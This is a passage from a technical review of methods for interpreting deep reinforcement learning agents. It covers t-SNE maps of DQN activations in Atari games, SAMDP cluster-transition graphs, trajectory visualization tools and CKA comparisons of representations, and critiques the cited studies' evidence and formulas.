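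Even those states may not have been new to the network. During training, the agent at first chose all its actions at random, and it still chose 10% of them at random after the first million frames. The replay memory also mixed experience from many earlier versions of the policy. Q-learning is designed to learn from such data, so states generated by something "other than its own policy" could still have appeared in training.

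t-SNE tends to group states that are close in time, which keeps separate recordings apart. Human and agent dots mixed anyway, which suggests that their activation vectors were close. It is still unknown whether the network handles the human states well. A direct check would be to restore the emulator to a state that only the human reached, let the agent play on from there, and compare its return with its value estimate.

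### Colouring by hand-made features

Zahavy and colleagues went further in 2016 by colouring their maps according to quantities extracted from the game, such as the ball's position. The network doesn't output these quantities, so the bound on Q-values doesn't explain why they vary smoothly across a map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a layer of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side, so the ball gets above the bricks and destroys many from there. Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. In one the ball was heading for the tunnel, in another it was on the right of the screen, and in the third it was bouncing back after hitting bricks. The value rose as fewer bricks remained in the tunnel and was highest when the tunnel opened. Other clusters covered play after the tunnel opened and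 differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks.

A bug in the emulator sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is complete, and the states that follow made up one of these later clusters. Their values were as high as those in the other tunnel clusters. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent's representation reflects the game's dynamics and not only the pixels.

But a network that grouped screens by appearance might well produce this cluster too, because a ball above an unbroken layer of bricks looks unusual. Ordinary training is enough to explain the high value, since it raises the estimate for positions from which the ball goes on to hit many bricks.

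Colouring the Breakout map by time revealed a weakness in the agent's play. When only a few bricks were left, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced along a fixed path without hitting any of them. This conclusion is fairly safe because the recorded frames show the repetition directly, and the map only helped the researchers find it.

The Seaquest map split mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver aboard, but some of the smaller clusters reflected visual appearance. States at the end of a life fell into three groups, according to whether the submarine was black and white, had turned into drops or had vanished. A flickering oxygen bar distinguished two of the low-oxygen clusters.

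The split by diver is harder to explain by value estimates or pixel similarity. The value estimate followed the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies, but it did not rise with a diver, whether aboard or still waiting for rescue. A diver aboard also changes few pixels. However, when oxygen runs low, the agent eventually goes up for air if it has a diver, but hovers just below the surface if it doesn't. The two sets of screens therefore differ in more than the diver marker, and those other differences may partly explain the cluster.

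In Pacman, the clusters followed the number of bricks left to eat, and states within a cluster shared a pattern of bricks and a location in the maze. Time is a serious confounder here because the number of bricks can only fall during a game, and this agent collected the four bonus bricks in a set order at very specific times. The brick count therefore closely tracks elapsed time, and the order of play could account for the gradient.

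One Pacman cluster contained the states in which a bonus box worth 100 points was visible, yet the agent gave these states low values. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to reward clipping during training, which makes the box worth no more than an ordinary brick.

Zahavy and colleagues also looked at how the network represents the beginning and end of a game. All the final states lay in one zone. The initial states lay in small, separate zones, and their value estimates were wrong. At the first step there are no earlier frames, so the algorithm fills three of the four frame slots with zeros. This sets 21,168 of the 28,224 input numbers to zero and produces an input unlike nearly everything else in training. Zahavy and colleagues suggest repeating the first frame instead, but leave this for others to test. The map works well for finding bugs here because anyone can check the suspected bug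 without it, by comparing early value estimates with actual returns.

### Internal model, or sorting by value and appearance?

Zahavy and colleagues use these clusters and a graph of the transitions between them to support a much broader claim, that a DQN learns "an internal model" of the game without being trained to. This is almost trivially true in the sense that a network with accurate Q-values, which predict future reward, must contain some information about the future. The more interesting claim is that the hidden layer represents more about what will happen next in the game than it needs to estimate reward.

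A simpler explanation is that the layer places two states close together when they look alike and have similar Q-values. Most of the clusters above fit both explanations, because the ball's position, the oxygen bar and the remaining bricks are visible on screen, and most of them affect the score.

To tell the two apart, a researcher could search the recording for pairs of observations that have nearly the same Q-values but lead to different situations a second or two later, and compare them with pairs that are just as far apart in pixels and as close in Q-value but have similar futures. If the trained network separated the first set of pairs more than the second, value and appearance alone would not explain the separation. Repeating the comparison with an untrained network would show how much the architecture contributes.

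It is important to match the Q-values of all the actions rather than only the largest. In Seaquest, having a diver aboard does not raise the state's value, but it should raise the Q-value of surfacing, because the agent loses a life if it surfaces without one. The output layer could therefore require states with and without a diver to be separated.

A second test is to use a simple predictor to predict a later event, such as where the ball will be in one second, from the activation vector. The same kind of predictor would also need to be tested on the current pixels, the Q-values and the activations of an untrained network. Only clearly better predictions from the trained network's activations would support the stronger claim. Both tests are proposals that follow from the argument here. Hand-coloured maps cannot replace them, because a feature can divide a map neatly even when the network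 only passes on what was in its input.

### A readable map and a capable agent

The maze experiment by Touati and colleagues shows that a readable map can imply little about performance. Their agents first learned features of the maze without any reward, then had to use them to reach 20 goals. The table gives the average score across goals for agents trained on one of three data sets, and the share of feature directions whose variance exceeded a small threshold.

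| Source of the features | Maze visible in the t-SNE map? | Score | Share of directions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | yes | 4 | 0.31 |
| Predicting the next state | yes | 8 | 0.15 |
| Contrastive learning | yes | 736 | 1.0 |
| Forward-backward representation | yes | 710 | 1.0 |
| Low-rank model of transitions | yes | 759 | 1.0 |
| Untrained network | no, nearly a circle | 9 | 0.38 |
| Predicting the action taken | unclear | 4 | 0.33 |
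| Predicting the next state's features | unclear | 8 | 0.32 |
| Laplacian eigenfunctions | unclear | 707 | 1.0 |
| Low-rank model of long-run visits | unclear | 532 | 1.0 |

Three of the five methods with a readable map did well, as did two of the five without one. This small difference is fragile, because contrastive learning scored only 12 and 19 on the other two data sets.

The reason is that most of the agents approximate the reward by a weighted sum $z \cdot \varphi(s)$ of the features $\varphi(s)$. If the features are just the coordinates, this sum is $z_1 x + z_2 y$, a slope that is highest at an edge of the maze. No choice of weights gives it a peak at a goal in the middle, so the coordinates are nearly useless for reaching goals this way, even though they make a perfect map.

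Touati and colleagues contrast this with a ring of $n$ positions, where the two features $\cos(2\pi s/n)$ and $\sin(2\pi s/n)$ are enough. Using the goal's own features as weights gives

$$\varphi(g) \cdot \varphi(s) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi (s - g)}{n}\right)$$

which has its peak exactly at the goal $g$, wherever that is.

In the maze, the last column of the table perfectly separates the successful methods from the others, which the maps do not. But it isn't a general measure of quality. For a simulated four-legged robot, the features learned by predicting the next state used only 0.15 of their directions but scored best of the ten methods on three of four tasks.

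This was a small maze, and a DQN uses its hidden layer differently, so readable maps may be more informative elsewhere.

### Cleaner clusters as evidence for a training method

Other researchers use maps to argue that one training method produces better representations than another. In *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning*, Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022) study distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate several "expert" networks. They propose that a good representation should group states with the same best action. They argue that a DQN's representation can place states that call for different actions very close together, which risks poor generalisation.

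This objection is too broad. Suppose the agent prefers action $a$ to $a'$ by a margin $m$ in one state, and $a'$ to $a$ by $m'$ in another. The output formula then requires

$$\|h(o) - h(o')\| \ge \frac{m + m'}{\|w_a - w_{a'}\|}$$

States with different preferred actions need vectors that are well apart when the choice of action matters a great deal, but their vectors can be close when it hardly matters. In the Pong example from Mnih and colleagues, all actions have a Q-value of about 0.7 while the ball is far from the paddle, so there is no obvious reason to separate these states by preferred action.

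As well as inspecting their t-SNE maps, Guillet and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover the action from the representation and reported its accuracy. On Space Invaders, accuracy rose from 76% for the experts to 95% for the student. It rose on all eight games they tested, although the change on Breakout, from 77% to 79%, was smaller than the variation between runs.

A number is better than a visual impression, but this one partly follows from the network's design. In a plain DQN, the output weights form a linear classifier that always recovers the network's chosen action. The networks in this study output a distribution of returns for each action, so the boundaries between actions need not be exactly flat, but the action still depends very directly on this layer.

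The results on new levels are a more useful test of whether separability matters. In a simplified pendulum task, both the classifier's accuracy and the student's performance on unseen levels improved as the number of experts grew. The evidence from video games is less encouraging:

- In BigFish, the accuracy rose from 95% to 98%, but the student failed to match the experts even on the levels they had trained on. Almost no agent succeeded on new levels.
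- In Jumper, the accuracy rose from 76% to 81%, again with almost no success on new levels.
- In CoinRun, the accuracy rose from 93% to 97%, and the student solved more than half of 100 unseen levels. Guillet and colleagues point out that running right and jumping as soon as possible is often enough to finish a level.

They note that 50 training levels are few for games like these, which may explain some of the failures. Even so, states became better separated by action in BigFish and Jumper, but the agents could not cope with new levels.

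Jain, Majumder and colleagues (2023) make a weaker version of the argument in *CRC-RL*. They trained agents to control simulated bodies from images, using a method that adds two training objectives to CURL, an earlier method. They divided the agents' continuous actions into five groups with a clustering algorithm, coloured t-SNE maps by group, and judged that their method gave "more pristine clusters" with fewer outliers.

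These activations come from the encoder that supplies the policy, so the maps do concern the agent. But Jain and colleagues give no score for how clean the clusters are, and the comparison is confounded because, after 49,000 training steps, the two agents may differ in skill, in the states they visit and in the actions they choose. An agent that has settled into a regular movement might produce tidy clusters for that reason alone. The maps add little to the stronger evidence for the method, which is its reward. That reward was higher than CURL's on all six tasks in the main comparison, by between 3% and 40%.

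### Maps that leave the agent out

Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compares five agents on CoinRun, including a DQN and several that earn an extra reward for exploring. Its maps of "agent embeddings" show compact, well-separated clusters for one of the exploring agents and a diffuse cloud for the DQN. Pandev takes this to mean that the exploring agent, unlike the DQN, has a meaningful abstraction of the game.

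For each agent, Pandev collected game frames and trained a separate variational autoencoder to compress each frame into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. The dots on the maps represent these numbers, not the agent's activation vectors. The agent's network affects the maps only by determining which frames the autoencoder receives.

The same problem affects the paper's other evidence about representations. The autoencoder's blurry reconstructions of the DQN's frames show only that this autoencoder did worse on those frames, though Pandev reads them as a sign that the agent's encodings were underdeveloped. The silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, was 0.46 for the best agent and 0.28 for the DQN. These scores compare two collections of screenshots, each encoded by a different autoencoder.

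The maps may still reflect behaviour, since an agent that explores more widely will meet a different range of scenes. Pandev's methods section accurately describes the autoencoder as a tool for analysing each agent's "state distribution". Pandev also warns that clustering scores can mislead, because the DQN scored well on one despite exploring the least, and suggests that the DQN's representations are narrow and overfitted. A simpler explanation for the score is that an agent that explores little produces many similar frames. To compare the representations themselves, one would show all five agents the same frames and record the hidden-layer activations in each agent's own network.

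## How transitions between clusters describe behaviour

A map of points doesn't show the order in which the states occurred. The Breakout map has clusters for digging a tunnel and for bouncing the ball above the bricks, but the points don't show whether the agent always finishes the tunnel before it moves on. One remedy is to count how often the agent moves from each cluster to every other and draw the counts as a graph.

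The group that made the 2016 DQN maps developed this idea in two papers. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) drew such graphs on top of t-SNE maps, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) added ways to choose among them. The group calls the graph a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of a task, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. "Aggregated" means that clusters replace single states, and "semi" means that one choice can last for many steps.

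### Building the graph

Zahavy and colleagues set out five stages. The researcher first chooses the features that describe each state, such as coordinates, pixels or activations. For the Atari games, they used the state's two t-SNE coordinates and the DQN's value estimate, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

Clustering comes next. Ordinary k-means places $K$ centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Zahavy and colleagues changed the assignment so that it also considers the $w$ steps before and after the state:

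$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \|x_j - \mu_i\|^2$$

If $\bar x_t$ is the mean of the points in the window, the sum splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \|x_j - \mu_i\|^2 = (2w+1)\,\|\bar x_t - \mu_i\|^2 + \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \|x_j - \bar x_t\|^2$$

Only the term with $\mu_i$ depends on the centre, so the rule amounts to smoothing the path with a moving average before assigning each point to a cluster. If the path jumps elsewhere on the map for a single step, that state will usually stay in the same cluster as its neighbours in time.

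The third stage defines a skill as a passage from one cluster to another. When the agent enters cluster $c_i$ and later leaves it for $c_j$, everything it does in between counts as one use of the skill $\sigma_{ij}$. This definition is loose, because a DQN has a single policy with no separate routines, and any clustering would yield "skills" in this sense.

The fourth stage estimates the transition probabilities between clusters and the length and reward of each skill. If the agent leaves a cluster 40 times, going to B 30 times and to C 10 times, the transition probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. A skill's length $k$ is the average number of steps it takes, and its reward is the discounted reward the agent collects during those steps. On Atari, Zahavy and colleagues ignored passages shorter than two steps and dropped transitions with a probability below 0.1, so the graph is simpler than the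 agent's actual behaviour.

A transition can have a probability of 0.75 even though the DQN picks its best action and the researchers treat the games as deterministic. Baram and colleagues let the agent act at random 5% of the time while recording, so over a skill of 20 steps, the chance of at least one random move is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A cluster can also mix situations that lead to different places.

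The estimates give each cluster a value. If $r$ lists the expected reward of the skill that starts in each cluster, and $\gamma^k P$ is the transition matrix with each entry discounted for the length of its skill, the Bellman equation for the graph is

$$v = r + \gamma^k P\, v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = (I - \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$$

All three papers print a plus sign in place of the minus. Suppose an agent alternates between two clusters, spending 10 steps in each and collecting a reward of 1 per visit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct formula gives a value of 10.5, while the version with the plus sign gives 0.53, less than the first reward alone. The plus sign is probably only a misprint, since the researchers report that their cluster values closely match the DQN's estimates.

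### There and back in a gridworld

The fifth stage is choosing a model, but all the later stages depend on the features from the first. Zahavy and colleagues show this with a simple maze in which an agent starts at the origin, walks to a ball and returns. The agent's state is $(x, y, b)$, where $b$ is 0 before it reaches the ball and 1 afterwards.

The way out and the way back overlap, so clustering the squares by position puts both journeys in the same clusters. When the agent crosses a cluster once in each direction, it leaves once towards the ball and once towards the start, so the graph gives each exit a probability of 0.5. This describes an agent that wanders back and forth at random, but the real agent never turns round before it reaches the ball. The transitions between clusters aren't Markovian, because the next cluster depends on where the agent came from.

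The remedy is to move the return journey elsewhere:

$$\varphi(x, y) = \begin{cases} (x, y) & \text{if } b = 0 \\ (2L - x,\; y) & \text{if } b = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the width of the maze. If $L$ is 10, a square at $x = 3$ stays at 3 on the way out and moves to 17 on the way back. The clusters now match the two journeys, and the graph shows one loop.

The researchers wrote this transformation by hand, knowing that $b$ mattered. They claim that training a DQN produces a similar separation automatically. The split in the Seaquest map between submarines with and without a diver is the closest parallel.

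### Choosing a model

K-means starts from random centres, and the researcher has to pick $K$ and $w$, so the procedure yields many candidate graphs. Zahavy and colleagues rank them by four criteria. In the table, $n_i$ is the number of states in cluster $i$.

| Criterion | Definition | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | $\lVert v - v_{\text{SAMDP}} \rVert / \lVert v \rVert$, with $v$ the DQN's mean estimate in each cluster | graphs whose values match the network's |
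| Inertia | $\sum_t \min_i \lVert x_t - \mu_i \rVert^2$ | compact clusters |
| Intensity factor | transitions out of clusters, divided by transitions inside them | long stays |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i n_i \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$ | clusters with one likely exit |

(Baram and colleagues print the intensity factor the other way up and prefer large values, which also favours long stays.)

The researchers tried 77 combinations of cluster count $K$, from 15 to 25, and window size, from 1 to 7. They chose this range for $K$ because they found larger models too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. They ranked the models on each of four criteria, then compared the top one from every list, the top two, and so on until a model appeared in all four. The finished graph is therefore not evidence that the agent divides the game into about 20 situations, since the researchers set the range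 of $K$ for ease of analysis.

The significance test compared the chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none scored better. This is a weak test because random labels would make the agent seem to jump to an arbitrary cluster at nearly every step and would spread each cluster over the whole map. K-means minimises inertia directly, and the time window keeps consecutive states together, so the method would beat random labels on a recording of almost anything that changes smoothly.

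Even a meaningless clustering can score well. If a researcher cuts the recording into 20 consecutive blocks and calls each one a cluster, the agent moves from each block only to the next, so the entropy is zero and the intensity factor is excellent. Raw pixels and an untrained network, clustered with the same search over $K$ and $w$, would again be more demanding controls.

A low value error is also only weak evidence for a particular clustering. The graph's values come from recorded rewards, and the DQN's estimates are predictions of those rewards. When the predictions are accurate, the values and estimates should roughly agree for many different clusterings.

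### Reading the Atari graphs

In Breakout, the graph recovered most of the structure that the researchers had found by hand. Ben Zrihem and colleagues describe one cluster with a single main exit, in which the agent digs the left tunnel, and two others with several exits and blurred average screens. Zahavy and colleagues read the transitions by hand and found that the agent didn't leave the tunnel-digging clusters until the tunnel was open. In Pacman, the clusters correspond to the agent collecting the bonus bricks from the bottom left, top right, bottom right and top left corners in turn.

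The transitions in Seaquest, also read by hand, show a refuelling routine. After picking up a diver, the agent enters the routine at one of two places on the map, depending on its oxygen. It keeps shooting until the oxygen is critically low and then surfaces. In another part of the map, it surfaces too early, with oxygen to spare. A person can check all of this in the game frames, so the description of the agent's behaviour does not depend on how good the clustering is.

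It is harder to draw conclusions about the network from the transition graph, because a good deal of the graph's sparseness would appear without any learning. Zahavy and colleagues take the small number of transitions as a sign that the clusters are well localised in time and space, but consecutive states usually land close together on the map, so the agent can mostly pass only between clusters that border each other. On a flat map, at most 54 of the 190 pairs among 20 regions can share a border, although the value coordinate allows more.

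Clustering the t-SNE coordinates also carries the map's distortions into the graph. A false gap in the map can split one continuous activity into two clusters, so that the transition between them is counted as a "skill". If t-SNE places two distant groups of activation vectors side by side, they can merge into one cluster with several exits. Zahavy and colleagues tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but kept the map because it was fast and gave "nice results".

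The best evidence that the graph contains useful information comes from held-out games. The researchers built a SAMDP from 100 games and estimated separate transition probabilities from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. In 60 new games, they "ejected" the agent once its transitions looked more like those of the low-scoring games. In Breakout, the average reward of the games without an ejection was 36% above the average of all 60. The difference was 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman.

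Transitions therefore help to predict a bad game. Nobody took over when the agent was ejected, and those games were left out of the average, so the percentages don't measure improvements in play. The experiment also didn't compare transitions with a simpler predictor, such as the score so far or the DQN's own value estimate.

### Trajectories for people to inspect

Later tools keep individual paths visible. *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) draws trajectories as lines on a UMAP map, with several agents or training checkpoints on one layout. One view merges nearly identical states and bundles the lines between them, which makes it easier to see where trajectories diverge. The main map shows observations. A separate view puts a map of the network's activations beside it and links the dots for the same state, which can reveal screens that the network doesn't yet distinguish.

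Eight experts tried the tool on Atari games over two rounds. In Breakout, all eight spotted critical events such as the ball breaking through the bricks. In Seaquest, four out of five noticed that the trained agent had learned to refill its oxygen, but only two realised that it needed divers to do so. It is uncertain how much the map helped, because no comparison group worked without it and the experts relied heavily on the reward curve and game images in the first round. They also often found the map hard to interpret in that round. The researchers then added views, which the experts rated well.

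Horizontal position in the Seaquest map correlated strongly with the agent's value estimate, although the map showed observations. The value estimate followed the oxygen level, which is visible on the screen. A map can therefore sort states by value without using the network's activations.

Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* for people who know nothing about reinforcement learning. They used a variational autoencoder to compress frames from recordings of six kinds of agent in the Atari Zoo. They then clustered the codes by similarity and time and decoded the median code of each cluster into a picture, which reduces a whole game to a short chain of pictures. As in Pandev's maps, the codes come from the autoencoder, not the agent, so the chains describe the agent's behaviour but not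 its representation.

Nine participants with a computer science background had to match an animation to one of six trajectories, which they saw either as chains of pictures or as full animations. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two formats in any of the five games. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the chains preserve the important information, but nine people are too few to establish this, since even nine correct answers against five would not reach significance in the test they used. The participants preferred a simple row of pictures in chronological order to the two-dimensional map.

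### Agents with memory

A DQN's activations depend only on its current input. A recurrent network also uses its own activations from the step before:

$$h_t = \Psi(h_{t-1}, f_t)$$

where $f_t$ stands for the features of the current observation. The same view can therefore produce different activation vectors, depending on what came before it.

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) displays the agent's memory without projecting it. The agent moves through a three-dimensional maze from the game Doom, where it has to collect four items in a fixed order and dies if it collects the wrong one. It sees only 90 degrees of its surroundings, so it has to remember which items it has collected and where it saw the others. The display is a heat map with one row for each of the recurrent layer's 128 units and one column for each time step. Users can filter it by events, such as an item coming into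 view, and compare units.

This avoids the distortions of a map but leaves the reader with 128 rows to search. Jaunet and colleagues treat strong activation as a sign of influence because, they argue, modern training makes strong activation unlikely in an unused unit. The argument is incomplete, because a unit's effect on the action also depends on the weights applied to its output. A unit that switches on when the armour appears might still have no effect on where the agent goes. Three experts evaluated the interface, which tested the tool's usefulness to specialists more than it tested the agent.

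Liu and Borisyuk (2024) came closer to testing the network in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has to reach a hidden target at the end of a corridor, either by a long route or through a shortcut that a pink wall sometimes closes. They recorded the activations of the 64 units in its recurrent layer over 100 episodes, projected these vectors with UMAP and clustered the result with k-means. They then plotted the agent's locations in the environment for each cluster.

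In well-trained agents, the clusters matched segments of the routes. One boundary separated the corridor from the area below it, and others often separated the long route from the shortcut, even where both crossed the same floor. This resembles the separation in the gridworld, except that the transformation here was not handwritten.

Liu and Borisyuk made their main measurement in all 64 dimensions of the activation vectors rather than on the map. They took the vectors from before the agent entered the corridor, split them by the route it went on to take, and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. This pairs vectors across the two sets so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. They divided the total by the number of pairs and by the largest distance in the data. The score rose during training, along with the agents' use of the shortcut.

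A better agent might score higher only because it sees different things. It takes the long route mainly when the pink wall is there, so the wall alone could separate the two sets. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement using only episodes with an open shortcut. They also replayed one agent's actions and recorded how all the other networks responded to the same sequence of views. The score still rose with training in both cases, which is good evidence that the networks themselves had changed.

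Liu and Borisyuk interpret the separation as a sign of the agent's intended route. The replay makes this doubtful, because the networks distinguished routes that another agent had chosen. The recurrent layer may simply accumulate evidence about the current route from the starting position, heading and recent views. Testing for a plan would require comparing moments when all of these match but the agent's later choices differ. They leave it to future work to switch off units and see whether the agent's navigation changes.

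### Gait phases in 2026

The most recent work again uses graphs of clusters, now for simulated walking bodies. In March 2026, *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* reported that a trained HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body, moves through a repeating series of phases with some branches, and that fairly simple rules describe its actions within each phase. The method didn't work well on other bodies. In May, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) revised the method in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* and added the four-legged Ant and two-legged Walker2D to the bodies studied.

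One change in the new version addresses the gridworld problem. Two steps can have almost the same posture but lead to different movements, so clustering postures alone merges them. The new version describes each step by its state and action and the next state and action. UMAP projects these features onto a plane, and a clustering algorithm divides the plane into 2 to 20 phases.

The other change concerns how to choose the number of phases. The old version minimised the entropy of the next cluster, counting steps that stay in the same cluster. Long phases make the next cluster easy to predict, so the criterion tended to merge distinct movements. The replacement, which the researchers balance against the number of phases, is

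$$C_{\text{ext}} = \sum_i w_i\,(1 - P_{ii}) \max_{j \neq i} P_{ij}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of steps in cluster $i$ and $P_{ii}$ the probability of staying there. It rewards frequent exits to a single destination, whereas the SAMDP's intensity factor rewards long stays.

The score rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for Ant, from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah and from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D. The score also depends on how long the phases last. In a perfectly regular cycle whose phases each last $\ell$ steps, the agent leaves a phase with probability $1/\ell$ and always moves to the same next phase, so the score is $1/\ell^2$, or about 0.02 for phases of seven steps. Walker2D's low score may therefore reflect long phases more than irregular ones.

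Dividing a regular cycle into twice as many phases also raises the score, because it halves the length of each phase and quadruples $C_{\text{ext}}$. The average number of phases rose from 6 to about 10 for Ant and from about 6 to 12 for Walker2D, which would be enough to explain gains of this size. HalfCheetah is a fairer comparison because its number of phases hardly changed, and its score improved only slightly. A separate measure of how consistently the transitions circle the centre of the map also rose for all three bodies, though it varied a lot between runs.

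Yasui and colleagues projected states and actions, not the network's activations, although they present the phases as structure inside the trained policy. Any body that runs steadily repeats its postures, so a cycle would appear in these data even if a hand-written controller moved the legs. The researchers checked the phases against rendered images of the bodies, without a user study or intervention on the agent. To connect the phases to the network, one could cluster its hidden activations on the same steps and check whether the clusters separate similar postures that lead to different movements.

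## Comparing representations across agents and training runs

Researchers often want to know whether two agents have learned similar representations, or how one agent's representation changed during training. Placing two t-SNE maps side by side doesn't answer either question, because the hidden units of two networks have no shared order. Swapping units 7 and 300 of a DQN's hidden layer, along with all their weights, would leave every Q-value unchanged, so there is no reason for unit 7 to do the same job in two networks that started from different random weights. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this lack of alignment as a key challenge in analysing hidden representations.

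t-SNE uses only distances, so the order of the units doesn't affect it, but it fits each map separately. Rotating or mirroring a map leaves its cost unchanged. A cluster at the top left of one agent's map may therefore contain the same states as a cluster at the bottom right of another's.

Stacking the two activation matrices and fitting a single map is no better, because the program would compare unit 7 of one network with unit 7 of the other. Even if the second network were a copy of the first with its units shuffled, its dots would probably form separate clusters.

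### A shared map of the console's memory

Such and colleagues avoided the problem by mapping the Atari console's 1,024 bits of memory, which have the same meaning whichever agent is playing. They pooled the memory states from all available runs of a game and fitted one t-SNE map to them, with the same settings as for their activation maps.

In Seaquest, they compared three algorithms: A2C, an actor-critic method; evolution strategies, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights; and Ape-X, a variant of DQN. A2C and evolution strategies visited similar states, while Ape-X occupied a separate part of the map. Consistent with this, videos of the agents showed that A2C and evolution strategies had settled on the same mediocre way of playing.

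Such and colleagues got a similar result without a map by training an image classifier to predict from a single frame which algorithm had been playing. In Seaquest, the classifier tended to confuse A2C, evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm with one another. It was otherwise quite accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.88 in Seaquest and between 0.73 and 0.96 across 13 games (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is the best value). If the researchers split the frames at random, though, near-identical neighbouring frames ended up in both the training and test sets, which would inflate these scores.

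Distances between memory states can also poorly reflect distances in the game. If the map treats every bit as a separate column, moving a submarine from position 127 to 128 changes all eight bits of its position byte, while moving it from 0 to 128 changes only one.

The more important limitation is that a memory map compares where agents go but not how their networks represent what they see there. For example, across a sample of games, A2C's first-layer filters gave more weight to the current frame than to the three earlier ones, while the filters from evolution strategies did not. The two algorithms can therefore reach the same states in Seaquest with networks that process the screen differently.

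### Centred kernel alignment

To compare the networks themselves, one can ignore individual units and check whether both networks treat the same pairs of states as similar. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher shows both networks the same $n$ observations, records the activation matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtracts the mean from each column. The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ then has one entry for each pair of states, the dot product of their activation vectors, and $L = YY^\top$ is its counterpart for the other network. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between $K$ and $L$, treated as two long lists of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is usually calculated as

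$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* prints the two norms in the denominator squared, which must be a slip, because a representation would then generally not score 1 against itself.)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) comes from research on kernels, functions that rate how similar two inputs are. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) reports that a kernel's alignment does not correlate well with its performance unless one centres the data first. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed using CKA to compare neural networks. It has become one of the most widely used measures for this purpose, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025).

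Rotating the activation space does not change the score, because $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$ for any rotation $Q$. The same holds for shuffling the units, which solves the ordering problem. Multiplying all activations by one constant also leaves the score unchanged, because the constant cancels, but stretching a single unit does change it.

Methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), such as SVCCA, also ignore this kind of stretching. CCA finds a weighted sum of one network's units that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of the other's. The weights can take any value, so the scale of a unit doesn't matter, but this freedom can also produce a match between unrelated networks. With 500 observations and 512 units, plain CCA will usually find perfect correlations between any two networks, because each has enough units to fit any pattern across the observations.

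### How the scale of one feature changes the score

Take four Seaquest states that cover every combination of low or high oxygen and no diver or a diver aboard. Agent A has a single unit, which encodes oxygen as $(-1,-1,1,1)$. Agent B has the same unit and another for the diver, $(-1,1,-1,1)$. For these two agents, $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 = 16$, $\|X^\top X\|_F = 4$ and $\|Y^\top Y\|_F = \sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$, so

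$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16}{4 \times 5.66} \approx 0.71$$

If B's diver unit is three times as strong, $\|Y^\top Y\|_F$ rises to $\sqrt{4^2 + 36^2} \approx 36.2$ and the score falls to 0.11. B still contains the same information, and dividing the diver unit's output weights by 3 restores every Q-value. The two versions of B would then choose the same action in every state, yet their CKA with each other is only 0.78.

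A high score can be just as misleading. If one agent encodes oxygen at strength 3 and the diver at strength 1, and another encodes only oxygen, their CKA is 0.99, even though the second agent's representation doesn't encode whether a diver is aboard.

Davari and colleagues examined the reliability of CKA in 2022. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), a theoretical paper on how to compare neural networks with brains, adds to the criticism by noting that CKA is sensitive to unequal scaling, duplicated or redundant features, and biased sampling. Duplicating a feature is equivalent to scaling it, so nine copies of B's diver unit would change the Gram matrix exactly as much as tripling the unit's strength, and CKA would again fall to 0.11.

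Yamins and Nayebi also show that a CKA close to 1 guarantees that a rotation and a single rescaling will nearly turn one representation into the other. This is reassuring for the features with the most variance, but in the example with a CKA of 0.99, the diver accounts for only a tenth of the first agent's variance, so the fit can be good without matching it. A high CKA is therefore mostly evidence that two networks share their strongest features, and a low one may reflect only a difference in scale.

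There is no agreed threshold for a high score. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022), which studies transformers for reinforcement learning from recorded data, treats scores above 0.38 as high, a value the researchers picked by eye from a plot of the scores. It reports that most of the high scores came from normalisation layers.

### Similar layers, different behaviour

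Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, trained two agents that behaved very differently even though their representations had high CKA. The agents had the same design, including an image encoder, a transition network that predicts the next hidden state, and a critic. One agent maximised reward. The other used active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. This objective adds a term to the reward that favours agreement between the transition network and the encoder.

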